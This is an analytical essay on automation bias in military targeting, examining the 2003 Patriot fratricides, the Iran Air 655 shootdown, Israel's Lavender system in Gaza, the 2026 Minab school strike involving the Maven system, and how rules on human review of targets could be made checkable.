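Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can fire at aircraft and incoming missiles. Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as a Royal Air Force Tornado returned from a mission over Iraq. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them as the jet began its descent. Such missiles home in on radars. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

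The Patriot software followed its rules but wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a descending Tornado also met those criteria. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had little evidence that the label was wrong. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the airmen didn't know about. The battery also couldn't query a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, though a complete power failure might have prevented that reply too. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,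 so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the jet.

The Patriot crew had some general grounds for doubt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. If one sortie in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, there would have been about four false tracks and nine real missiles. The encrypted IFF system had also performed poorly in many exercises, so a missing reply was weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed. A crew in the first days of a war could not have known the totals, but training should have taught them how unreliable IFF was.

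Sources disagree about how much time the crew had. The British inquiry gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute might have been enough to radio the next battery, but ten seconds would not have been. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. However, if the missile had been real, the crew could have died waiting. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

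The crew would almost certainly not have fired without the machine's missile symbol. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, and the symbol was the crew's only reason to fire.

The machine's error was a cause of the shootdown, but there is only weak evidence that this crew was biased. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and none was a failure by the crew to follow their instructions. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and it attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure. In a statement to Parliament, the British minister Caplin (2004) also blamed the broad classification criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough.

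| Cause | What happened | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | A descending jet fitted criteria written for missiles worldwide | Those who set the criteria for this war |
| Identification signals | The Tornado did not reply, and the battery lacked the second set of codes | Aircraft engineers, and headquarters staff who distributed the codes |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Army commanders and trainers |
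| Possible operator bias | The crew accepted the label without waiting | The crew, in a minute at most |

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, but crews put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire until someone readied them.

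On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

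The machine's output was wrong, and the automation made a difference, because in semi-automatic mode an operator would have had to authorise the shot. The director gave an order that would have been safe in that mode but was fatal in the mode the batteries were in, either because he didn't know which mode that was or because he had forgotten. Human-factors specialists call this a mode error. He had not accepted a recommendation to fire, so telling him to trust the machine less would probably not have prevented the error, but a control that kept "ready" separate from "fire" in every mode would have.

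Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so automation bias could still have contributed after the launch. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this conclusion an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board knew by then that the track was false, and the public accounts don't identify the evidence that should have alerted the director in the seconds available.

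Those accounts also disagree about what happened. US Central Command released a summary of its investigation after more than 20 months (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). It said that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no further detail (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). Hawley maintains that the crews did what they had been trained to do. His 2007 report, like the summary, describes a misclassified aircraft, while his 2017 account describes a track with no real object behind it. The difference affects the second question, because a crew can check a real aircraft's speed, height and IFF reply, but a false track may leave them only another radar's picture to check. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes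 of these incidents.

Patriot operators elsewhere in the force had seen warning signs. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent part of the war with a Patriot battery, said that operators saw incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot shootdowns as examples of automation bias and write that operators followed the system although they had seen it make mistakes. That would be strong evidence of automation bias if the crews who fired had seen those mistakes themselves, but Riggs's account doesn't show that they had.

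### What Hawley found behind the crews' trust

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human role in the shootdowns. The study began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked about operators' "lack of vigilance" and absolute trust in automation. In the 2007 report, Hawley concludes that conditions had made the operators prone to automation bias. He also warns against blaming them too much, because he traces the problem to decisions others had made years earlier.

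The problems with Patriot began with its design. Its automatic mode used engagement logic from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and misidentification is more likely. Its designers gave little thought to which tasks the automation left to operators or whether people could do them.

Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army became more confident in the system, and units still believed that it would not mistake aircraft for missiles. Training emphasised routine drills, and inexperienced people often held key posts. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to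 such a limited standard.

This history makes it harder to call the operators biased, because people cannot adjust their trust to a fault nobody told them about. The testers and developers knew about the misclassifications, and they and the commanders overtrusted the system more clearly than the crews did.

Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. He writes that a specialist on the investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion. It found that the operating method was largely automatic, that operators had been trained to trust the software, and that this approach suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, but it also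 treated the poor IFF system and the weak data links between air-defence units as significant problems.

The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. A doctrine of quick, automatic engagement may therefore have saved lives as well as caused deaths. Hawley himself accepts that operators could not cope with a mass missile attack if they had to control every shot.

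Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on which incidents are counted. *Machine Failing* gives three in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. In the third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft, so Patriot did not attack anyone. Hawley counts two in 11, or 18 per cent. The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, so the only "anti-radiation missile" that US Patriot crews fired at in the war was the Tornado.

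### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which combines a powerful radar with computers and displays that track aircraft.

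The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares what the crew believed with what the ship's data tapes recorded. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitted an ordinary identification code. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet in the half-minute before the captain decided to fire, the crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. They were wrong about both the aircraft's identity and its altitude.

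#### How the airliner became an "F-14"

Early in the flight, an operator's IFF equipment picked up a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set the equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and it kept querying that area as the airliner flew away. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, with atmospheric conditions carrying the signal unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system.

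In this error, the equipment displayed a misleading signal, and contrary evidence was available because the signal never reappeared and the ship's main radar associated only the ordinary code with the aircraft. This resembles automation bias, although an operator, rather than the equipment, attributed the misleading signal to the airliner. Once the label was in the system, other people could easily have mistaken a colleague's inference for something the computer had established.

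#### Did Aegis "correctly identify" a civilian aircraft?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to illustrate the harm algorithm aversion can do. The official investigation does not support the claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the findings that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was a matter for human judgement. The contact was designated "unidentified assumed hostile" before it became an "F-14". The ordinary code it transmitted was consistent with an airliner, but a military aircraft could transmit it too.

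Aegis gave the correct altitude, but the crew did not use it. The testimony suggests that nobody considered the reading and rejected it, so the case does not appear to be one of algorithm aversion, although people often cite the unused altitude as an example of discounting the machine. The captain's adviser on air threats had the altitude on a readout in front of him and didn't check it. He said that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain rarely used his own readout, and the large screens he watched could not show altitude in real time.

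The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. That was long enough to look at a readout, and the adviser had the authority to correct the report. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would immediately have shown the aircraft climbing. This may be partly hindsight, because Crist had the whole flight path from the tapes, whereas the console gave altitude as a number with no sign of whether it was rising or falling. According to *Machine Failing*, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator during development in the 1970s. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended considering an "ascending" or "descending" display.

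#### The attack the crew expected

The Vincennes crew had many reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and the ship was already in a gunfight. The airliner took off late, headed towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. Navy medical specialists who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people under stress reject or misread information that doesn't fit what they expect.

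This explains the pattern better than distrust of the machine does. The crew accepted a single stray signal that fitted an attack and overlooked a steady series of altitude readings that did not, whereas people who distrusted their equipment would be expected to doubt both.

Scenario fulfilment is hard to test, though, even if it is easy to diagnose afterwards. *Machine Failing* describes later examinations that put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. One reconstruction, by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, raises the possibility that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who looked up the old number would then have received a correct report of a descent, but for the wrong aircraft. If so, they were misled by the system rather than ignoring it. Another possible explanation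 is that somebody misread the decreasing distance to the airliner as its altitude. The official investigators could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the data, and Crist noted that the console of the man who made most of those reports would have shown a climb.

Crowe and Crist disagreed on the fourth question. Crowe thought that the captain would probably have fired even without the F-14 label or the reports of a descent, because the aircraft was still approaching, unidentified and silent. Crist thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The captain's earlier caution favours Crist's view. He had refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because the ship's electronic sensors had not confirmed the threat, so a report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait again.

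The investigation focused on the Vincennes crew. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report and none to RCA, which built the system. Crist issued a letter of censure to the adviser, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

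## Investigating AI-assisted strikes: Gaza and Minab

In the Vincennes case, investigators could compare the crew's accounts with the ship's tapes. No comparable record is public for two recent cases that people often cite as automation bias: Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza, and the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Most of the evidence comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. The four questions about the Patriot and Vincennes cases still apply, but the answers are less certain, and some are disputed.

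### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. A separate system called the Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets.

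According to the officers, the military checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90 per cent had a connection to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, commanders approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring staff to examine the intelligence behind each mark. One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that a review took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the marked person was a man. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) repeats the "rubber stamp" description and the error rate of up to 10 per cent, and says the errors contributed to the high number of civilian casualties.

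The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that combines many sources can also produce a score, and reviews can last 20 seconds even when a rule requires an independent examination. Logs showing which files each reviewer opened, and for how long, would settle much of the dispute, but none are public.

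The Gospel is better documented, because the military described it on its own website in late 2023. The military said that the system produced recommendations for human researchers, and that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. A complete match is a poor measure of safety, because it would occur if the machine were always right but also if the researchers accepted whatever it recommended.

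#### What a 20-second review could catch

If the officers' account is accurate, the review would have caught almost none of Lavender's errors. The people it wrongly marked reportedly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Nearly all of them would pass a check that they were male. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 marked people are marked wrongly, and five of those 100 are women (the five is an invented figure). Removing those five would lower the error rate from 10 per cent to about 9.5.

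The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 14 per cent, or between 2,600 and 5,200 of the 37,000. The figure is also based on whether people had a connection to Hamas, a looser standard than taking part in the fighting.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 15 minutes each, it would take 9,250 hours, which 50 analysts working seven hours a day could finish in less than four weeks. The army may have needed those analysts for other work, but someone had to decide that the other work mattered more than longer reviews.

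### When following the machine is an order

If a commander knows that one in ten of the software's marks is wrong and orders staff to accept every mark on a man, an analyst who obeys may understand the software's accuracy and so have no automation bias. Biased and unbiased analysts who followed this order would put the same people on the list, so changing the order would alter the list but training analysts to be more sceptical would not.

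If the officers describe the order accurately, the third of the four questions points to whoever gave it, because the analysts had neither the time nor the instructions to use contrary evidence. Calling the cause a policy doesn't make the deaths more acceptable, and it may make the responsibility heavier, since a commander who sets an error rate in advance has time to consider it that an analyst with 20 seconds lacks.

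Commanders can have automation bias too. The officers told +972 that the number of marked people changed with the military's threshold for counting someone as a militant. A sample taken at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at a lower one. Suppose that 90 per cent of the first 20,000 marks are right, and that lowering the threshold adds 10,000 more, of which 60 per cent are right. Accuracy over the whole list falls to 80 per cent. A commander who still relies on the original 90 per cent trusts the machine too much, even if every analyst follows instructions perfectly.

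The setting, like a detector's threshold, implies a judgement about how bad a mistake is. If commanders allow attacks on people with only a 60 per cent chance of being militants, they are treating an attack on the wrong person as at most 1.5 times as bad as leaving a militant alone. At 90 per cent, the ratio is at most nine. These ratios cover only the marked person.

Commanders separately set how many bystanders an attack could kill. According to the officers, the military permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks. The military says it weighs the expected harm for each target and does not attack when that harm would be excessive. Under the limits the officers described, ten attacks could kill 150 to 200 bystanders, while an average of one of the ten targets would be wrongly marked. Many attacks would have killed fewer bystanders than the limits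 allowed. But if the officers described the limits accurately, most of the permitted civilian deaths would still have been permitted even if Lavender had made no errors.

In December 2024, The Washington Post published another account, which described disagreements within Israeli intelligence about the quality of AI-derived material and a wartime loosening of the requirement for humans to corroborate Lavender's predictions. Some researchers take this to mean that the cause was the confidence levels commanders accepted, rather than analysts believing whatever the software produced. That reading fits the +972 account, though both accounts relied on anonymous sources, who may have overlapped. It also fits the Israeli experiment in which military personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from a machine, since those participants had not been ordered to accept it.

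Whether the attacks would have happened without Lavender also depends on policy. The officers said that before the war, the military had approved attacks of this kind only on senior militants in their homes, and that it then extended this approval to all members of Hamas's armed wing. People working by hand could not have produced tens of thousands of names quickly, so the policy created demand for the software and was practicable only with it. Removing either the policy or the software would probably have spared many of the people who were wrongly marked.

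### How the school at Minab stayed on the list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. President Trump had suggested Iran could be to blame. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

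The published death tolls differ, partly because some count only children. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died, according to Калинин's Russian-language summary, *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026). A UN mission put the deaths at 157. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). By July, the Iranian state broadcaster was using a figure of 168, in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

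The building had once been part of a base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with target data, kept labelling the building as part of the base.

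The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, says that one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected its entry.

| Date | What had happened at the site | What the targeting record showed |
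|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence separates the school from the base | Military facility |
| 2018 | Commercial satellite images show bright walls and a football pitch | Military facility |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in a separate system | Military facility |
| February 2026 | The school is in use | Military facility |

Outdated imagery is only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence, the entrances and the painted walls had been there for at least three years. If that date is right, the old pictures should also have shown a school. Either they weren't sharp enough, or reviewers saw a military building because they had already read in the record that it was one. In the second case, the repeated reviews were not independent checks, because every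 reviewer started from the same label.

The underlying database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out longstanding deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder reports that some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence.

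### Human error in March, overreliance in September

Many commentators blamed AI within days of the strike, but the first detailed reports rejected that explanation. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and suggested human error, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They described the compound as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. Central Command had probably kept it on a list the United States compiled over decades.

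In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to faulty intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, says that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System. US officials said that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

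In March, journalists wanted to know whether AI had picked out the school. The available evidence suggests that people had put the building on the list long before Maven existed. The September finding instead concerns why nobody took it off, and software can contribute to that failure without selecting anything. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence but moved it into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it.

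The September account deserves somewhat more weight because it describes what investigators found after months of work, whereas the March sources spoke within three weeks of the strike. But it also comes from unnamed officials, and some of the people involved have an interest in where the blame falls. A command that skipped a check can protect itself by blaming the software, while the software's maker and the officers who bought it can benefit if old records are blamed instead.

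Accounts of what AI did on the first day also conflict. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, which is closer to Defense One's account. Air Force Times reports that House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. No public answer seems to exist, and Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

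### Was it automation bias?

| Question | Best current answer | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the machine wrong, or silent when it should have warned? | Maven apparently gave no warning | Unnamed officials report this. Palantir denies that finding such gaps was its job. |
| Was contrary evidence available? | Yes, in satellite images and online | The images are public. The 2019 note is known only from unnamed officials. |
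| Did staff have the time and authority to use it? | Probably in the years before the war, but unknown for the final review | No public record |
| Would the strike have happened without the machine? | Quite possibly | Inference |

The first answer depends on what Maven was supposed to do. If it had no function for detecting outdated records, the lack of a warning was not evidence that a record was current. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records. Staff who believe that the software catches 80 per cent of them will expect four to remain, but without that function all 20 will. Treating the lack of a warning as a clearance is complacency if staff had reason to know better. If the manual or the training gave them the impression that Maven checked its sources, the responsibility lies mainly with whoever wrote that material. Patriot crews were in a similar position when nobody told them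 that their system could mistake aircraft for missiles.

Palantir's reply may accurately describe its contract. But it also means that one party thought the software was checking the data while the other thought the customer was. An investigator should ask for any document that assigned the task.

Contrary evidence was easy to find. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings and that it had been online for years. But staff may not have been able to consult the 2019 note, either because they had no access to the system that held it or because they didn't know it existed. An investigation that treats everything in any government computer as available will blame people for ignoring evidence they never had.

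Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the Minab strike than for a strike on a target found during an operation. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets to check a recent satellite picture and search the internet would take about 167 hours, or 24 people working one seven-hour day. That is a modest number of people for a headquarters planning a war. But nobody outside the military knows how many reviewers there were or what else they had to do.

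According to Albergotti's account of that last review, the common practice was to request a computer comparison of old and new images only after a reviewer noticed an anomaly. The comparison therefore could not help with a building that nobody suspected. To catch a case like Minab, the software would have to compare images of every target by default.

The fourth question is the hardest. Without Maven, planners would still have received the same label from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which years of human review had failed to correct, but staff might have checked it more carefully. As an invented example, suppose 90 in 100 headquarters would have let the entry through if they expected Maven to catch outdated records, and 70 in 100 if they did not. The expectation would then account for 20 of the 90 strikes, which gives about a 22 per cent chance that it was decisive in this one. Overreliance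 can therefore be real and still not be the most likely reason for the strike.

Speed may also have been a separate factor. Without Maven, planners might have had fewer targets ready for the first day, and a building left for the second week could have had another review. But extra time does not protect a building if every reviewer uses the same old record.

#### Individual staff and the command

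Part of the Minab failure also seems to have resulted from policy. US doctrine includes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that this step is optional. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered this check. If a commander chose to skip it, an analyst's trust in Maven was at most a secondary cause.

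In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places the responsibility with the institution. She compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The comparison shows that such mistakes did not begin with AI. It can't show whether AI makes them more or less common, because nobody has published the rate at which they occur.

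The policies in the two cases would still differ in kind. The officers in Gaza described an error rate that commanders knew and accepted. In the Minab case, no one is reported to have known how many records were out of date or to have accepted that number. Investigators can ask commanders to justify an error rate they accepted, but if no one has measured the rate, an audit is needed first.

Such an audit could start with the more than 13,000 targets struck, all of which the White House described as legitimate on 8 April, according to Klare. People noticed the error at Minab because many children died, but an outdated entry for an empty warehouse would probably have attracted no attention. Investigators could take 300 struck targets at random and compare each record with imagery from just before the attack. Even if they found no outdated entries, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent,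 or 130 of the 13,000.

### An inquiry that remains unpublished

The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same article cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By then the report had been nearly finished for months.

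As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published its report on the Minab strike. The most useful contents would be routine details: what the screen showed about the age of the record, which files the last reviewers opened, how long they spent, and whether anyone ordered the optional vetting. Outsiders could use these details to replace most of the guesses in the table. A general finding of "overreliance on AI" would be much less informative, because it could mean that an analyst was careless or that a command had planned its staffing around a function the software didn't have.

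### What Central Command changed

Without waiting for publication, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information on civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

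Whether these checks are independent depends on what the software reads. Checking the old target file for contradictions may not reveal an error, since the file on the Minab school could have been consistent but wrong. Recent satellite images, maps and business listings come from outside the military's records and could have exposed the error. As in the earlier calculation about two algorithms that share a database, rereading the same record removes few of the errors it causes. Public accounts don't show how much of the new checking relies on each kind of source, or whether Maven can now read the system that held the 2019 note.

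A school with painted walls and a long online presence is easier to identify from open sources than a clinic in a private house or a family that recently moved into a disused barracks. Finding nothing online is weak evidence that no civilians are at a site, particularly where few people use the internet or a war has cut it off.

AI can also add false evidence. Keating describes a September 2026 CNN report about a US plan to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. An analyst using AI had wrongly reported that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, though the public account doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI or what contrary evidence there was. The incident is another reason for a checking system to show where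 each report came from.

The new software checks may also change how carefully staff review targets. This would affect the result in the example of 1,000 targets with 20 outdated records.

| Who checks | Outdated records left |
|---|---|
| Staff alone, catching half | 10 |
| Software catching 80%, and staff who still catch half of the rest | 2 |
| Software catching 80%, and staff who stop checking | 4 |
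| Software catching 40%, and staff who stop checking | 12 |

In the last row, the upgrade is worse than having no software check. Central Command could find out which row describes its staff by including records it knows are outdated in an exercise, but no results of such a test are public.

The number of warnings should be manageable. If the software catches 80 per cent of the 20 outdated records and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 current ones, it will raise 65 warnings, 16 of them correct. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 33 hours, far less than examining all 1,000 targets in the same detail. A command under pressure could still be tempted to dismiss the warnings in bulk, since three in four would be false.

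Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own, and The Yeshiva World reports that it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases either. That restriction is sensible, because a faulty model with permission to edit them could spread its mistakes to every other user. But it means that a person has to enter each correction from Maven in the target database, the step that failed after the analyst's note in 2019. It is unclear from the public accounts of the changes whose job that now is.

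## Writing rules for human review that can be checked

Most rules on military AI require human involvement without specifying what the human must look at, for how long, or what happens if they refuse to approve a target. An inspector checking compliance can establish only that somebody pressed a button. The general law of armed conflict requires more, although most of it predates AI-assisted targeting.

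### What the law requires when nobody has checked a cue

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed forces fight. Its main rules on checking targets are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, regards the duties below as customary, which means they bind every state.

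People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In case of doubt, the Protocol also requires them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. In the earlier example of 50 targets among 10,000 objects, an unchecked cue had an 18 per cent chance of being right, so an attack based only on that cue would be unlawful. A better detector reduces the doubt but does not remove the duty to verify. Even if 98 per cent of cues were right, a planner who could check a recent picture in two minutes would still have to do so.

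Many states define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A commander with ten reviewers and 1,000 targets might argue that a 15-minute check of each was not feasible. But the duty applies to planners, who chose the number of reviewers and the number of targets. The argument is reasonable when rockets are already in the air, but much weaker when the strikes could have been delayed a week.

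Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A cue gives a type of object and a position. Someone who accepts it without looking further, or who confirms only that the label is right, does not meet this duty, because they don't know who lives nearby and so have no basis for choosing a smaller weapon or a later hour.

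Finally, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This requires someone who keeps watching after approval and can reach the firing unit. If nobody has checked the cue, an error in it may never become apparent. On its own, the duty to cancel would favour people who avoid looking, so the duty to verify matters more for cueing.

The law has trouble assigning responsibility for an error when many people contributed to it. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases meant to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's correct location. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against holding the aircrew responsible, because they had been given the wrong target, and against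 holding senior leaders responsible, because another agency had misinformed them. Similar reasoning could protect everyone involved in the Minab strike if each person relied on information from someone else.

### What newer rules add

#### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The policy's central requirement, as Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US diplomats told UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. An inspector therefore has no fixed level to measure against.

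The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and it lists cueing targets to operators as one of their possible functions. It therefore seems to cover ATLAS, which is attached to a gun. Maven is harder to classify because it is a planning system that passes its output to separate weapons.

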